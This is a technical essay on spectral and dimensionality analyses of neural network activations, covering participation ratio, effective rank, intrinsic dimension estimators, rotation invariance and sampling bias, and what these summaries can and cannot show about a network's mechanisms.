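# Spectral and dimensionality analyses of neural representations: what they can and cannot establish about mechanisms

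## What spectra and dimension measures compute

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Spectral and dimensionality analyses are statistical summaries of how these activations vary across inputs. They describe whether the variation is mostly along a few directions or spread over many, and how many coordinates are needed to locate one input among the others. Neuroscientists apply the same methods to recordings of brain cells, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field.

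These methods require only the activations, which is a large part of why they are popular. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) lists applications ranging from theories of how well a layer separates categories to the design of brain–computer interfaces. Whether such a summary supports any conclusion about the computation is a separate question. A mechanism is the series of steps by which a network turns its input into its output, described precisely enough to predict the effects of interfering with it. The usual formulas don't describe such steps. They are functions of a table of numbers, and we should know exactly which functions before asking what we can infer from them.

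### From activations to a spectrum

A layer with Q units represents each input as a vector of Q activations. For P inputs, these vectors form the rows of the representation matrix X, which has one column per unit. Subtracting each column's mean makes every unit average zero over the inputs. The covariance matrix is then C = XᵀX / P. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the entry in row i and column j measures how much units i and j vary together.

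An eigenvector of C is a direction in activation space that multiplication by C stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor of the stretch. Because C is symmetric, it has Q such directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue equals the variance of the activations along its direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) consists of finding these directions and ranking them by variance. As Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, explain, the procedure yields the best low-dimensional approximation to the data in terms of squared error. The eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, are the spectrum. (A Fourier spectrum, which records power at each frequency, is a different object.)

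Software often decomposes X directly into singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which relate to the eigenvalues of C by λᵢ = sᵢ² / P. Each eigenvalue is a variance, so each singular value is proportional to a standard deviation. Published numbers therefore differ depending on which of the two is used.

### Soft counts of dimensions

The obvious measure of dimensionality is the rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. It is nearly useless on real data because a tiny perturbation can change it (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*), and a little noise in every unit raises it to its maximum. Many researchers therefore count the components needed to reach a threshold, such as 80% of the variance. Others prefer a soft count, which varies continuously and needs no threshold.

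Almost all soft counts start from each component's share of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ. Suppose a layer's nonzero eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1. They add up to 8, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Value for 4, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of λᵢ above 0 | 1 to min(P, Q) | 4 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / Σpᵢ² | 1 to rank | 2.91 |
| Spectral entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0 to ln(rank) | 1.21 |
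| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | exp(H) | 1 to rank | 3.36 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | exp(H), with pᵢ = sᵢ / Σs | 1 to rank | 3.83 |
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ₁ | 1 to rank | 2 |
| Power-law exponent | α, where λₙ ∝ n^(−α) | 0 upwards | no meaningful value |

The participation ratio divides the squared sum, 64, by the sum of squares, 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22, which gives about 2.9. It equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Adding one very small eigenvalue to those D barely changes the participation ratio but raises the rank by one. Chun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that if the number of leading components kept matches the participation ratio, they typically explain 70–80% of the variance. In the example, the first three explain 87.5%, so the rule is only approximate.

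Effective rank also measures dimension, but it uses entropy. The shares of variance add up to one, so we can treat them as probabilities. Their entropy is zero when a single direction holds all the variance and largest when every direction holds the same amount. Effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, which is the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy. For shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 × ln 2, or 1.21, and the effective rank is 3.36.

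Stable rank is the crudest of the three. It is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the spectra 4, 2, 1, 1 and 4, 4, 0, 0 both have a stable rank of 2.

These counts belong to one family, which Del Giudice (2020) describes in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists. The family comes from the Rényi entropies, which generalise ordinary entropy with a parameter q. A higher q gives more weight to the largest shares. Exponentiating the entropy gives the effective rank at q = 1, the participation ratio at q = 2 and the stable rank in the limit of infinite q. The result never increases with q, so the effective rank is the largest of the three and the stable rank the smallest, unless they are equal. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the participation ratio never exceeds the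 effective rank computed from the same eigenvalues, and that the two are equal when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

How much the choice of measure matters depends on the tail of the spectrum. An example adapted from Ipsen and Saibaba has 101 uncorrelated units, of which 100 have variance 1 and one has variance 100. The stable rank is 2, the participation ratio just under 4 and the effective rank 20. Without the high-variance unit, all three are 100. So the claim that "the layer has about four dimensions" can depend on a single unit out of 101, and another formula from the same family would have given 20.

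Interpreting a reported dimension requires knowing both the formula and the matrix, because the same name can refer to different quantities. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, defined effective rank for any matrix, using its normalised singular values. For the covariance matrix, the singular values are the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1. For the representation matrix, they are proportional to the square roots 2, 1.41, 1, 1, which are more even and give a higher effective rank of 3.83. Both calculations follow the definition, and *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) sensibly treats them as separate indices. Other papers use the same names for different formulas. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, calls the participation ratio "effective rank" and applies it to a matrix of sensitivities of outputs to inputs. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008),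 in *Sampling from large matrices*, call the stable rank "numerical rank", a term that others use for the number of singular values above a cut-off.

The power-law exponent α describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall across the whole spectrum. If the n-th eigenvalue is proportional to n^(−α), a plot of log λ against log n is a straight line with slope −α. A flat spectrum has α = 0, and a steeper fall means a larger α. As directions are added, the total variance converges only if α is greater than 1; otherwise it grows without limit. Researchers usually estimate α by fitting a line over some range of n, but a line can be fitted to any spectrum, whether or not it follows a power law. For example, the least-squares slope for eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 is −1.08, but four eigenvalues are too few to establish a power law. α also does not determine the number of dimensions. Eigenvalues of 1,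 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a participation ratio of about 16 if there are 100 of them and about 34 if there are 1,000.

### Curved surfaces and intrinsic dimension

All these measures work with linear directions. Suppose two units respond to an angle θ with activations cos θ and sin θ, and the inputs cover all angles evenly. The representations then lie on a circle. Each unit has variance 1/2 and the two are uncorrelated, so the two eigenvalues are equal and every soft count gives 2. But the circle's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point on it, is 1, because θ alone is enough.

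The gap can be arbitrarily large. Adding two more units with activations cos 2θ and sin 2θ gives four equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 4, but the activity still depends on a single angle. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) describes an example from the mouse thalamus, where cells track the direction in which the head points. Their joint activity lies on a ring with intrinsic dimension 1. The ring twists through the space of possible activity, so the number of linear dimensions it occupies, called the embedding dimension, is much larger.

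To estimate intrinsic dimension from data, one common approach looks at distances between neighbouring points. The method TwoNN takes for each point the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to the next nearest. On a smooth d-dimensional surface with locally even density, the number of points within a small radius r grows as r^d. The nearest neighbour is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, and the chance that the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds some value x is x^(−d). The logarithm of the ratio then averages 1/d, so the estimate is

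d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁),

with the sum running over all N points. The result can be any positive number; on clean data it should not exceed the number of units. Noise is another matter, because it spreads points into every direction at just the small distances that the method relies on. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, added noise to simulated data of known dimension and found that TwoNN and a related estimator drifted towards the number of measured variables.

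Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, describes the embedding dimension as an upper limit on the intrinsic one. This is true of the number of flat directions needed to contain the surface, but not of soft counts such as the participation ratio. A solid cloud of points with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 fills all four directions, so its intrinsic dimension is 4, but its participation ratio is 2.91. Del Giudice makes the same point with ellipsoids whose effective rank runs from 3 down to 1.5, all of which are solids with an intrinsic dimension of 3. Ipsen and Saibaba use "intrinsic dimension" differently, following a convention in matrix theory. They mean the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, which is the stable rank of the centred representation matrix. By that convention the circle has an intrinsic dimension of 2 rather than 1.

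### Choices that come before the analysis

A researcher has to make several decisions before computing a spectrum or dimension measure, and each can change the result more than the choice of formula does.

Most pipelines centre the activations first. Without centring, the mean activation vector counts as variation. Suppose the four-eigenvalue layer has a mean vector of length 4 pointing along its strongest direction. Leaving the mean in changes the eigenvalues to 20, 2, 1 and 1 and lowers the participation ratio from 2.91 to 1.42. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), on the similarity of language models' answers, reports a real case in which the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum of text embeddings. The dimensionality also generally depends on which mean is subtracted. Subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs gives what Chun and colleagues call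 the task dimensionality, while subtracting each input's mean over the units gives what they call the neuron dimensionality.

Dimension measures can depend on whether they are computed from the covariance or the correlation matrix. If the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 are the variances of four uncorrelated units, dividing each unit by its standard deviation makes all four equal, and every dimension count becomes 4. Del Giudice advises standardising when the scales of the variables are arbitrary. It is hard to say whether this is true of units in one layer, because a unit with small activations may still strongly affect the next layer if its outgoing weights are large. Without standardising, the measures at least describe the activity as the network produced it.

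The participation ratio also depends on the inputs. If we present the two-unit circle network with only a quarter of the angles, the points form a short arc, nearly a straight line, and the participation ratio drops from 2 to 1.09 although the network has not changed. Humphries raises this concern about brain recordings, where a simple task may exercise only a few of the dimensions that a population of neurons can reach. The number of inputs matters too, since the participation ratio of a small sample is biased and can never exceed the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. *BenchScope* (2026), which applies the participation ratio to tables of benchmark results, gives the example of a table with 3 rows and 3,098 columns, where the value cannot exceed 3.

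Researchers studying language models must also decide what each row of the data matrix represents. These models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce a vector for each. A thousand prompts of fifty tokens give 50,000 rows if every token counts, or 1,000 if the researcher keeps only the last token of each prompt or averages over its tokens. The covariance over all tokens is the sum of the covariance between the prompts' averages and the average covariance within prompts, but participation ratios do not add in this way. If each part varies along a single direction, each has a participation ratio of 1, while the total has a ratio of 1 if the directions are the same and 2 if they are perpendicular with equal variance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* therefore reports separate values within groups, between groups and for the pooled data.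 Token-level spectra can also be distorted by massive activations, which are extremely large values on a single token that barely depend on the input. Neuroscientists must similarly choose the length of a time step. When Humphries applied PCA to 95 neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia*, the number of dimensions fell as he lengthened the step.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a researcher makes and reports these choices while studying a network that tracks which way a robot faces as it turns, and finds that a layer's activity lies near a ring. The researcher could offer this finding as evidence for four claims, each stronger than the last: the activity has this shape, it carries information about the robot's direction, the network uses that information, and the network computes by a particular algorithm.

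Spectra and neighbour distances directly address only the claim about shape. Even that claim needs a comparison, because "low-dimensional" means low relative to something. Humphries cites a recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex in which 128 components accounted for some 86% of the variance. The team that made the recording took this as a sign of high-dimensional activity, but he observes that 128 is also about 1% of the possible maximum. A null model makes the comparison more rigorous. The researcher runs the same analysis on simulated or shuffled data that lack the structure of interest. For instance, shuffling each column of the representation matrix separately preserves every unit's variance but destroys the correlations between units.

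Researchers usually show that the activity carries information about the robot's heading with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a property from the representations and then tested on new inputs. A successful probe establishes that the information can be extracted, but not that anything in the network extracts it. Jazayeri and Ostojic make this objection about brains, noting that an experimenter can fit a linear decoder to a region, but there is no prior reason to think the brain relies on such a decoder. A dimension count does not limit how many properties a layer carries, because a network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. For example, three features can point along three directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, where no linear count can exceed 2.

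Use is causal, so testing it requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to activations, weights or training, made to see what else changes. For example, one could ablate (delete) the component of the activity that lies in the plane of the ring and check whether the robot gets lost. Wu and Pillow give a geometric example of why activity alone is not enough to establish use. Three neurons drive a downstream group through weights of rank 2, so two dimensions of their activity affect the group, while the third is a "private dimension" that can vary by any amount with no effect downstream. One cannot tell from the covariance of the three neurons which dimension is private, and it could well be the one with the most variance.

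Knowing which information a network uses is not enough to determine its algorithm. The robot's network might update its heading by rotating the activity around the ring with every turn, or it might keep a running tally of turns in earlier layers and convert the total into a ring at the end. In both cases, the final ring would look the same, a probe could decode the heading accurately, and ablating the ring would damage the network. Pushing the activity a quarter of the way around the ring would distinguish the two algorithms. If the network works by rotation, every later answer should be off by 90 degrees, whereas in the tally network the next turn would restore the correct heading.

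Humphries similarly distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing dimensions is a convenient way to describe neural data, from a strong one, that the few dimensions are how the circuit really operates. He adds that finding few linear dimensions is evidence for the strong principle, but finding many is not evidence against it, since the surface may be curved. These two claims are not quite consistent, because if a low count makes the strong principle more probable, a high count must make it at least slightly less probable. A low count is also weak evidence, since a simple task or a narrow set of inputs produces one too.

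## What the mathematics of a spectrum leaves undetermined

Richer tasks and broader inputs would make a dimension count better evidence, but some limits would remain even with unlimited, noiseless data. Networks that compute in different ways can have exactly the same spectrum. The spectrum can also differ greatly among networks that compute the same function. Most of these limits can be shown with a few lines of algebra.

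### Rotating a representation

Let X be a centred representation matrix with covariance C = XᵀX / P. To rotate the representation, we multiply every row by an orthogonal matrix R, meaning one for which RRᵀ = RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. The covariance becomes

C′ = (XR)ᵀ(XR) / P = RᵀCR.

If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then

C′(Rᵀv) = RᵀC(RRᵀ)v = RᵀCv = λ(Rᵀv),

so Rᵀv is an eigenvector of C′ with the same eigenvalue. This holds for all Q eigenvectors, so the two spectra are identical, and so is every dimension count that we compute from them. Rotation also preserves the distance between any two points, which means that TwoNN and similar estimators return the same intrinsic dimension.

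The next layer can undo the rotation. If it multiplies each row x by a weight matrix W, we can replace W with RᵀW, because (xR)(RᵀW) = xW. The network then gives the same output for every input, although each unit in the rotated layer is a mixture of the old ones. For example, suppose a layer stores two independent features, with variances 4 and 1, in separate units. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, each unit has variance 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. The eigenvalues are 4 and 1 in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether each feature has its own unit.

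Engineers rotate full-sized language models in this way. In a transformer, the architecture behind most of these models, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotated this vector in Llama-2 models and built the inverse rotation into the neighbouring weights. They wanted to store the activations with fewer bits, which is difficult when a few units take extreme values. With enough numerical precision, the output stays the same, partly because the model normalises each vector by dividing it by its length, which a rotation does not change. (The model also rescales individual units, but the weights can absorb this rescaling beforehand.) In the tenth layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the rotation removed the extreme values by spreading the variance over all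 the units, without changing the total. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves the same invariance, which matters there because someone could rotate a copied model to hide its origin.

Many networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to each unit separately. Rotating the activity just before or after that step generally changes what the network computes, so the individual units matter in such a layer. But the spectrum is the same for every rotation of the activity, so it contains no information about which set of axes is important.

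PCA also produces eigenvectors, which, unlike the eigenvalues, rotate with the data, but they need not point along the features. For example, if two independent features have variance 1 and directions 60 degrees apart, one principal component lies midway between them and the other is perpendicular to the first, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Neither component points along a feature, and two independent features along these components, with variances 1.5 and 0.5, would produce the same covariance.

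### Variance and use

Researchers who rank components by variance often assume that the ranking reflects importance. Wu and Pillow's private dimension shows why this is risky. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, x₁ with variance 100 and x₂ with variance 1, and its output is y = x₂. The output depends entirely on a unit with about 1% of the variance, and deleting x₁ would not change it. But the participation ratio is 1.02, so a researcher would probably call the layer one-dimensional and keep only x₁, which would preserve 99% of the variance and destroy the output.

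More generally, if a linear readout gives weight wᵢ to the activity along the i-th principal component, the variance of its output is

Var(y) = Σ wᵢ²λᵢ.

The spectrum gives only the λᵢ. The wᵢ depend on the next layer's weights. We can change the λᵢ by rescaling the activations, then adjust those weights to keep the output the same. For example, if we divide x₁ by 10, multiply x₂ by 10 and have the readout divide the new x₂ by 10, the output is unchanged, but x₂, the direction the readout uses, now has 99% of the variance.

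Evidence on how misleading variance is in real models comes from pruning, where engineers delete directions of the residual stream to make a model smaller. The existing method SliceGPT deletes the directions with the least (uncentred) variance. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) presents a method that also accounts for sensitivity, meaning how much a small disturbance along a direction changes the model's predicted probabilities. To remove a single direction u, this method minimises the product (uᵀCu)(uᵀHu), where C measures activity and H measures sensitivity. To remove several directions, it uses an approximation.

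Pruning 30% of Llama 3.2 3B raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.76 to 57.17 with selection by variance, but only to 30.14 with the combined criterion. In a separate test, Thrash and colleagues varied the direction of a disturbance while holding its size constant, and directions with higher estimated sensitivity generally changed the output more. But with 10% pruning of Phi-3 Medium, SliceGPT, which selects by variance, lowered average accuracy on downstream tasks only from 72.95% to 72.84%, while the combined criterion lowered it to 72.56%. Low-variance directions do tend to matter less in these models, but this is an experimental finding about trained models that could not have been derived from the spectrum.

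Training can also produce a mismatch between how much variance a feature carries and how much the network uses it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports this for networks in which hard features carried little variance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that weighting all components equally, whatever their variance, would introduce another large bias, because many components are only noise.

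### Counting features

For a layer in superposition, with more features than dimensions, we can calculate exactly what the spectrum looks like. Place n features in a plane, with feature k pointing along the unit vector at angle θₖ = 2πk/n. Exactly one feature is active for each input, and all are equally likely. For n of 3 or more, the vectors average to zero, and the entries of the covariance matrix are

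- variance of the first unit: (1/n) Σ cos²θₖ = 1/2
- variance of the second unit: (1/n) Σ sin²θₖ = 1/2
- covariance: (1/n) Σ cosθₖ sinθₖ = 0.

These values follow from cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2 and sinθ cosθ = (sin 2θ)/2, because the doubled angles are also evenly spread around the circle and their sines and cosines cancel. With n = 2 they don't cancel, since the two features point in opposite directions along one line. Both eigenvalues are therefore 1/2, and the participation ratio is 2, for any n ≥ 3. Two independent features of equal variance at right angles also give a participation ratio of 2.

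A later layer can recover all n features. A unit that measures activity along feature j receives 1 when j is active and at most cos(2π/n) otherwise, so a threshold between the two values tells the cases apart. The gap runs from −0.5 to 1 for three features but only from 0.998 to 1 for a hundred. In practice, noise therefore limits how many features the plane can hold, and the spectrum does not show this limit either.

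The same construction works in d dimensions with any n directions that together give equal variance in every direction, and every soft count then equals d. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods such as PCA cannot find more directions than the activations have dimensions. In the plane, however, a scatter plot of the activations would show n separate clusters. We lose this information when we reduce the activations to a covariance matrix. A method that used the full distribution of points could count the clusters, though it still might not find the features that the network uses.

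### One function, many representations

Rotating a representation changes the responses of individual units but preserves the spectrum. Stretching it can change the spectrum, yet the network's function stays the same if the next layer compensates. For example, a two-layer linear network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation h, then multiplies h by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden representation becomes Qh, but Q⁻¹ cancels Q in the next layer, so the network computes the same function.

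If Q stretches each principal component of the hidden layer by a factor cᵢ of our choice, each eigenvalue changes from λᵢ to cᵢ²λᵢ. We can therefore turn the nonzero eigenvalues into any positive numbers, and only the rank stays the same. For the layer with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, we can move the participation ratio from 2.91 to 4, or as close to 1 as we want, without changing any output.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived all the weight settings with which such a network fits its training data optimally. Some of these solutions have a higher rank than the task requires, because the hidden layer can carry irrelevant input directions as long as the output layer discards or cancels them. In a task that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, they chose an optimal solution in which the hidden representations of the items formed the outline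 of an elephant. When they let networks drift at random through the set of optimal solutions, the outputs stayed correct, but a linear decoder trained on the initial representation soon failed.

The training data do determine the spectrum within two classes of solutions. One class minimises the total squared size of the two weight matrices, and the other minimises that of the hidden activity and the output weights. Within each class, the data determine the hidden representation up to rotation or reflection, which leaves the spectrum unchanged. When the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, the two classes coincide, and the formulas of Braun and colleagues imply that the hidden eigenvalues are the singular values of the network's whole input–output matrix. For example, if the network multiplies one input pattern by 3 and another by 1, each layer multiplies them by √3 and 1, and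 the hidden variances are 3 and 1. The spectrum of such a network does describe its function. With correlated inputs, the two classes generally have different spectra even when they compute the same function.

So it matters whether real networks resemble these minimal solutions. Braun and colleagues proved that a network needs a minimal solution to be robust to noise in its weights, but not to perform well on new data or to be robust to noise in its inputs. Hidden activity multiplies any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies the effect of any error in W₁, so weight noise has the least effect when the hidden activity and the output weights are both small. Training that favours small weights would also push networks towards such solutions. It is therefore plausible that many trained networks have informative spectra, but inferences from those spectra rest on an assumption about training that we can't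 confirm from the activations alone.

These theorems cover only linear networks. Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class in the training set. Preserving the predicted classes is a looser condition than keeping the outputs identical, but some changes preserve a ReLU network's outputs exactly, such as scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor, or adding units with zero outgoing weights. Both can alter the spectrum. When noise was added to the weights, the performance of networks with these changes degraded faster than that of the originals, consistent with the linear theory.

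Most of these examples arguably stretch a hidden layer's coordinates without changing the mechanism, but they still make it hard to infer the mechanism from the spectrum. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a case where the mechanism changes too. The method trains recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, one after another on the same task, and penalises each new network if the activity of earlier ones linearly predicts its own. The later networks solved the tasks with different geometry and different dynamics, without the stable states that the usual solutions rely on. The need for a penalty suggests that ordinary training favours a narrower range of solutions. Mechanisms can also differ when the pattern of activity looks the same, as with rival algorithms for modular addition that share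 one Fourier spectrum.

### Computing on encrypted values

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, to show how far a system's representations can diverge from the computation it performs. A toy version for addition hides each number by adding a random key and keeping the last two digits. With keys 58 and 71, the numbers 3 and 4 become 61 and 75. Their sum is 136, which becomes 36. Subtracting both keys, again keeping two digits, gives the correct answer, 7. Yet if every number gets a fresh random key, the encrypted inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 99 whatever the originals were, and their spectrum is that of random noise.

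Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can carry out any circuit of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. Each step produces a new encrypted value, which decrypts to the value the original computation would have had at that step. A system can therefore follow an orderly algorithm while its internal states are, by design, extremely hard to decode. So failing to find structure in a network's activity does not prove that its computation lacks structure.

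The argument is about what is possible, and it gives no reason to expect trained networks to encrypt anything. Lampinen and colleagues note that computing this way is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar constraints may push learned systems towards simpler formats. A network that did encrypt its activity would also need to decrypt its final answer, so its weights would have to contain the key, which an analysis of one layer's activity would miss.

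### Features of the activations and features of the model

Since 2025, interpretability researchers have debated a broader argument about any method that analyses one layer's activations in isolation. According to this argument, such methods can find features of the activations, which help describe how the activity is distributed, but these may not match the features of the model, which are the variables its computation uses.

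Structure in a network's activations can come from the data rather than from the network's computation. For example, a network might compute some function of two inputs, x and y, and treat them as independent, while every pair (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will then lie on a curve as well, and an estimator such as TwoNN should give an intrinsic dimension of about 1. A researcher might well conclude that the network has learned the curve, even though nothing in the network's computation depends on it.

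As another example, suppose a network represents blue and red squares and circles with colour on one axis and shape on the other, each taking the value −1 or 1. The four kinds of object then lie at the corners of a square. Four evenly spaced features that are active one at a time would produce the same arrangement, up to scale. Because the entire set of points is the same, no analysis of these activations can determine whether the network has two features or four. The answer depends on whether later layers read colour and shape separately or have a detector for each kind of object. Sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of directions while using as few as possible at once, would favour the four objects, because each object then needs only one active dictionary entry.

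Intermediate steps in a computation add further structure. A layer of ten ReLU units can approximate x² as a weighted sum of ten bent lines, and only the direction given by the output weights affects later computation. PCA on the ten activations won't necessarily find that direction. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations points along it for every input, so one calculation that includes the next layer is enough to find it.

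Defenders of activation analysis reply that a layer's activations contain all the information that the rest of a simple feedforward network needs, so they are a sensible place to start. They add that researchers can test candidate features by intervening on them and discard any that do not affect the output, and that a description in terms of "red squares" may be useful to people even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Proponents of the argument answer that the raw values of the units also contain all the information, and nobody considers those an explanation. They say an intervention can show that a direction matters, but a direction close to the true one would have an effect too. They also argue that anyone who uses later layers to choose the features has accepted that the activations were not enough.

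I find the proponents' answers mostly convincing as logic, but how much they matter in practice is still an open question. The examples are constructed, and even proponents do not call them conclusive. In real models, reasonable assumptions about what features look like might resolve most of the ambiguity. We also need to know what the inputs represent, not just the weights, because the same weights could distinguish harmless categories on one set of inputs and dangerous ones on another.

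In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Bushnaq argues that a model's features may not form any single dictionary for its activations. In his example, a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction, perhaps for a calculation about houses. The activations can be written as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes, but adding the two sums would count everything twice. A dimension count could be at most 50, even though the model uses 1,050 features.

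A critic objected that "elephant" is then only a bundle of attributes, since the model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. Bushnaq accepted this but replied that circuits that depend on the elephant direction still exist, and would be hard to recognise in a description that lists only attributes. He suspects that such cases are common, but calls this a guess. He proposes breaking the weights into simple circuits first, then seeing which directions they read and write. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines the two approaches by learning activation features and weight components together.

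### What an exact rank establishes

One conclusion about computation does follow from the activations alone. Suppose the centred representation matrix has rank exactly k. Every sampled representation can then be written as

x = m + zB,

where m is the mean, B is a fixed matrix with k rows, and z is a list of k numbers that depends on the input. Whatever later layers do with x, however nonlinear, they compute some function of m + zB, and only z varies. On the inputs sampled, then, later layers reading this representation depend on at most k linear coordinates.

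The bound covers only the inputs sampled, and since P inputs can never give a centred rank above P − 1, a low rank is uninformative unless P is much larger than k. The bound also covers only what later layers read from this representation. In a transformer, a later layer may also receive information through other tokens, or through the residual stream if the representation is the output of a single component. Moreover, k is only an upper limit. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that makes two yes-or-no classifications, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect behaviour, however many the activity fills. Finally, k does not limit the number of features, as the hundred directions in a plane show.

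Exact low rank is rare in noisy data, but a network's design can guarantee it. For example, an attention head, which moves information between tokens, might compute 128 numbers and then expand them linearly into a residual stream 4,096 units wide. Its output would then have rank at most 128 on any set of inputs.

Soft counts give no such guarantee. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the participation ratio was 1.02, yet the output depended entirely on the direction that a count of one would leave out. To get a bound from approximate rank, we need to know how sensitive the later layers are. If moving the activity by a distance δ never moves the output by more than Lδ, then replacing the discarded components with their means changes the output by at most

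L × √(sum of the discarded eigenvalues)

in root-mean-square terms. In the two-unit example, L is 1 and the discarded eigenvalue is 1, so the bound is 1, which is the standard deviation of the whole output. The bound becomes useful only when L is small enough, and finding L requires either the weights of the later layers or experiments that disturb the activity and measure the result.

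## Sampling error and patterns that arise without a mechanism

Researchers who draw conclusions from a spectrum must estimate it from a limited number of inputs, and neuroscientists also from a limited number of cells. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten. Even an accurately estimated spectrum can have a striking shape for reasons unrelated to computation, such as a signal that drifts slowly over time.

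### How sample size changes a dimension count

If a layer's Q units produce only independent noise with variance 1, the true covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all Q eigenvalues are 1 and the true participation ratio is Q. In a covariance matrix estimated from P inputs, each off-diagonal entry will instead be a random number with mean 0 and variance of about 1/P.

These small errors add up. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. The diagonal contributes about Q, and the roughly Q² other entries contribute about 1/P each. The sum of the eigenvalues stays close to Q, so

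participation ratio ≈ Q² / (Q + Q²/P) = PQ / (P + Q).

With 1,000 units of pure noise, the estimated dimension is about 500 from 1,000 inputs and about 91 from 100. Even 10,000 inputs give only about 909. Someone who tested one such layer on 1,000 inputs and another on 100 could therefore find a fivefold difference in dimension between them.

Chun and colleagues derived a more general rule for layers that contain a signal. Let γ be the participation ratio of an imaginary table containing every possible input and unit. The value measured from P inputs and Q units then follows approximately

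1 / measured value ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ,

which has the same form as the law for electrical resistors in parallel. It assumes that P, Q and γ are large and that the rows and columns of the full table are centred and of equal length. Pure noise is the case where γ is infinite, because every extra unit adds another dimension. If γ is 50, a sample of 200 inputs and 100 units should give about 29.

The bias is small when the true dimension is far below both P and Q. With γ = 5 and P = Q = 1,000, the formula gives 4.95. An estimate of 5 from such a sample is therefore fairly reliable, while an estimate of 400 mostly reflects the sample size. Limited sampling lowers the estimate, but measurement noise usually raises it, because independent noise in each unit spreads variance over every dimension. We therefore can't always tell whether a published number is too high or too low.

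### A corrected participation ratio

Chun and colleagues traced the sampling bias to particular terms in the formula. Leaving centring aside, the denominator of the participation ratio is proportional to the average of the product

X(i,a) · X(j,a) · X(i,b) · X(j,b)

over all pairs of inputs i and j and all pairs of units a and b. If i and j are different inputs and a and b are different units, the expected value of this product is the squared covariance of the two units, which is what we want to measure. If i equals j, or a equals b, the product consists of squares and cannot be negative, even when the units are unrelated. In an infinite table such coincidences are a negligible share of the terms. In a sample they make up about 1/P + 1/Q of them, which inflates the denominator and lowers the participation ratio.

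The correction averages only terms with different inputs and different units, in both the numerator and the denominator. Centring introduces products of up to four inputs, so the method needs at least four. The numerator and denominator are then each correct on average, but their ratio is still slightly biased. For pure noise, the corrected denominator averages zero, so the estimate is unstable instead of consistently giving a misleading number such as 91.

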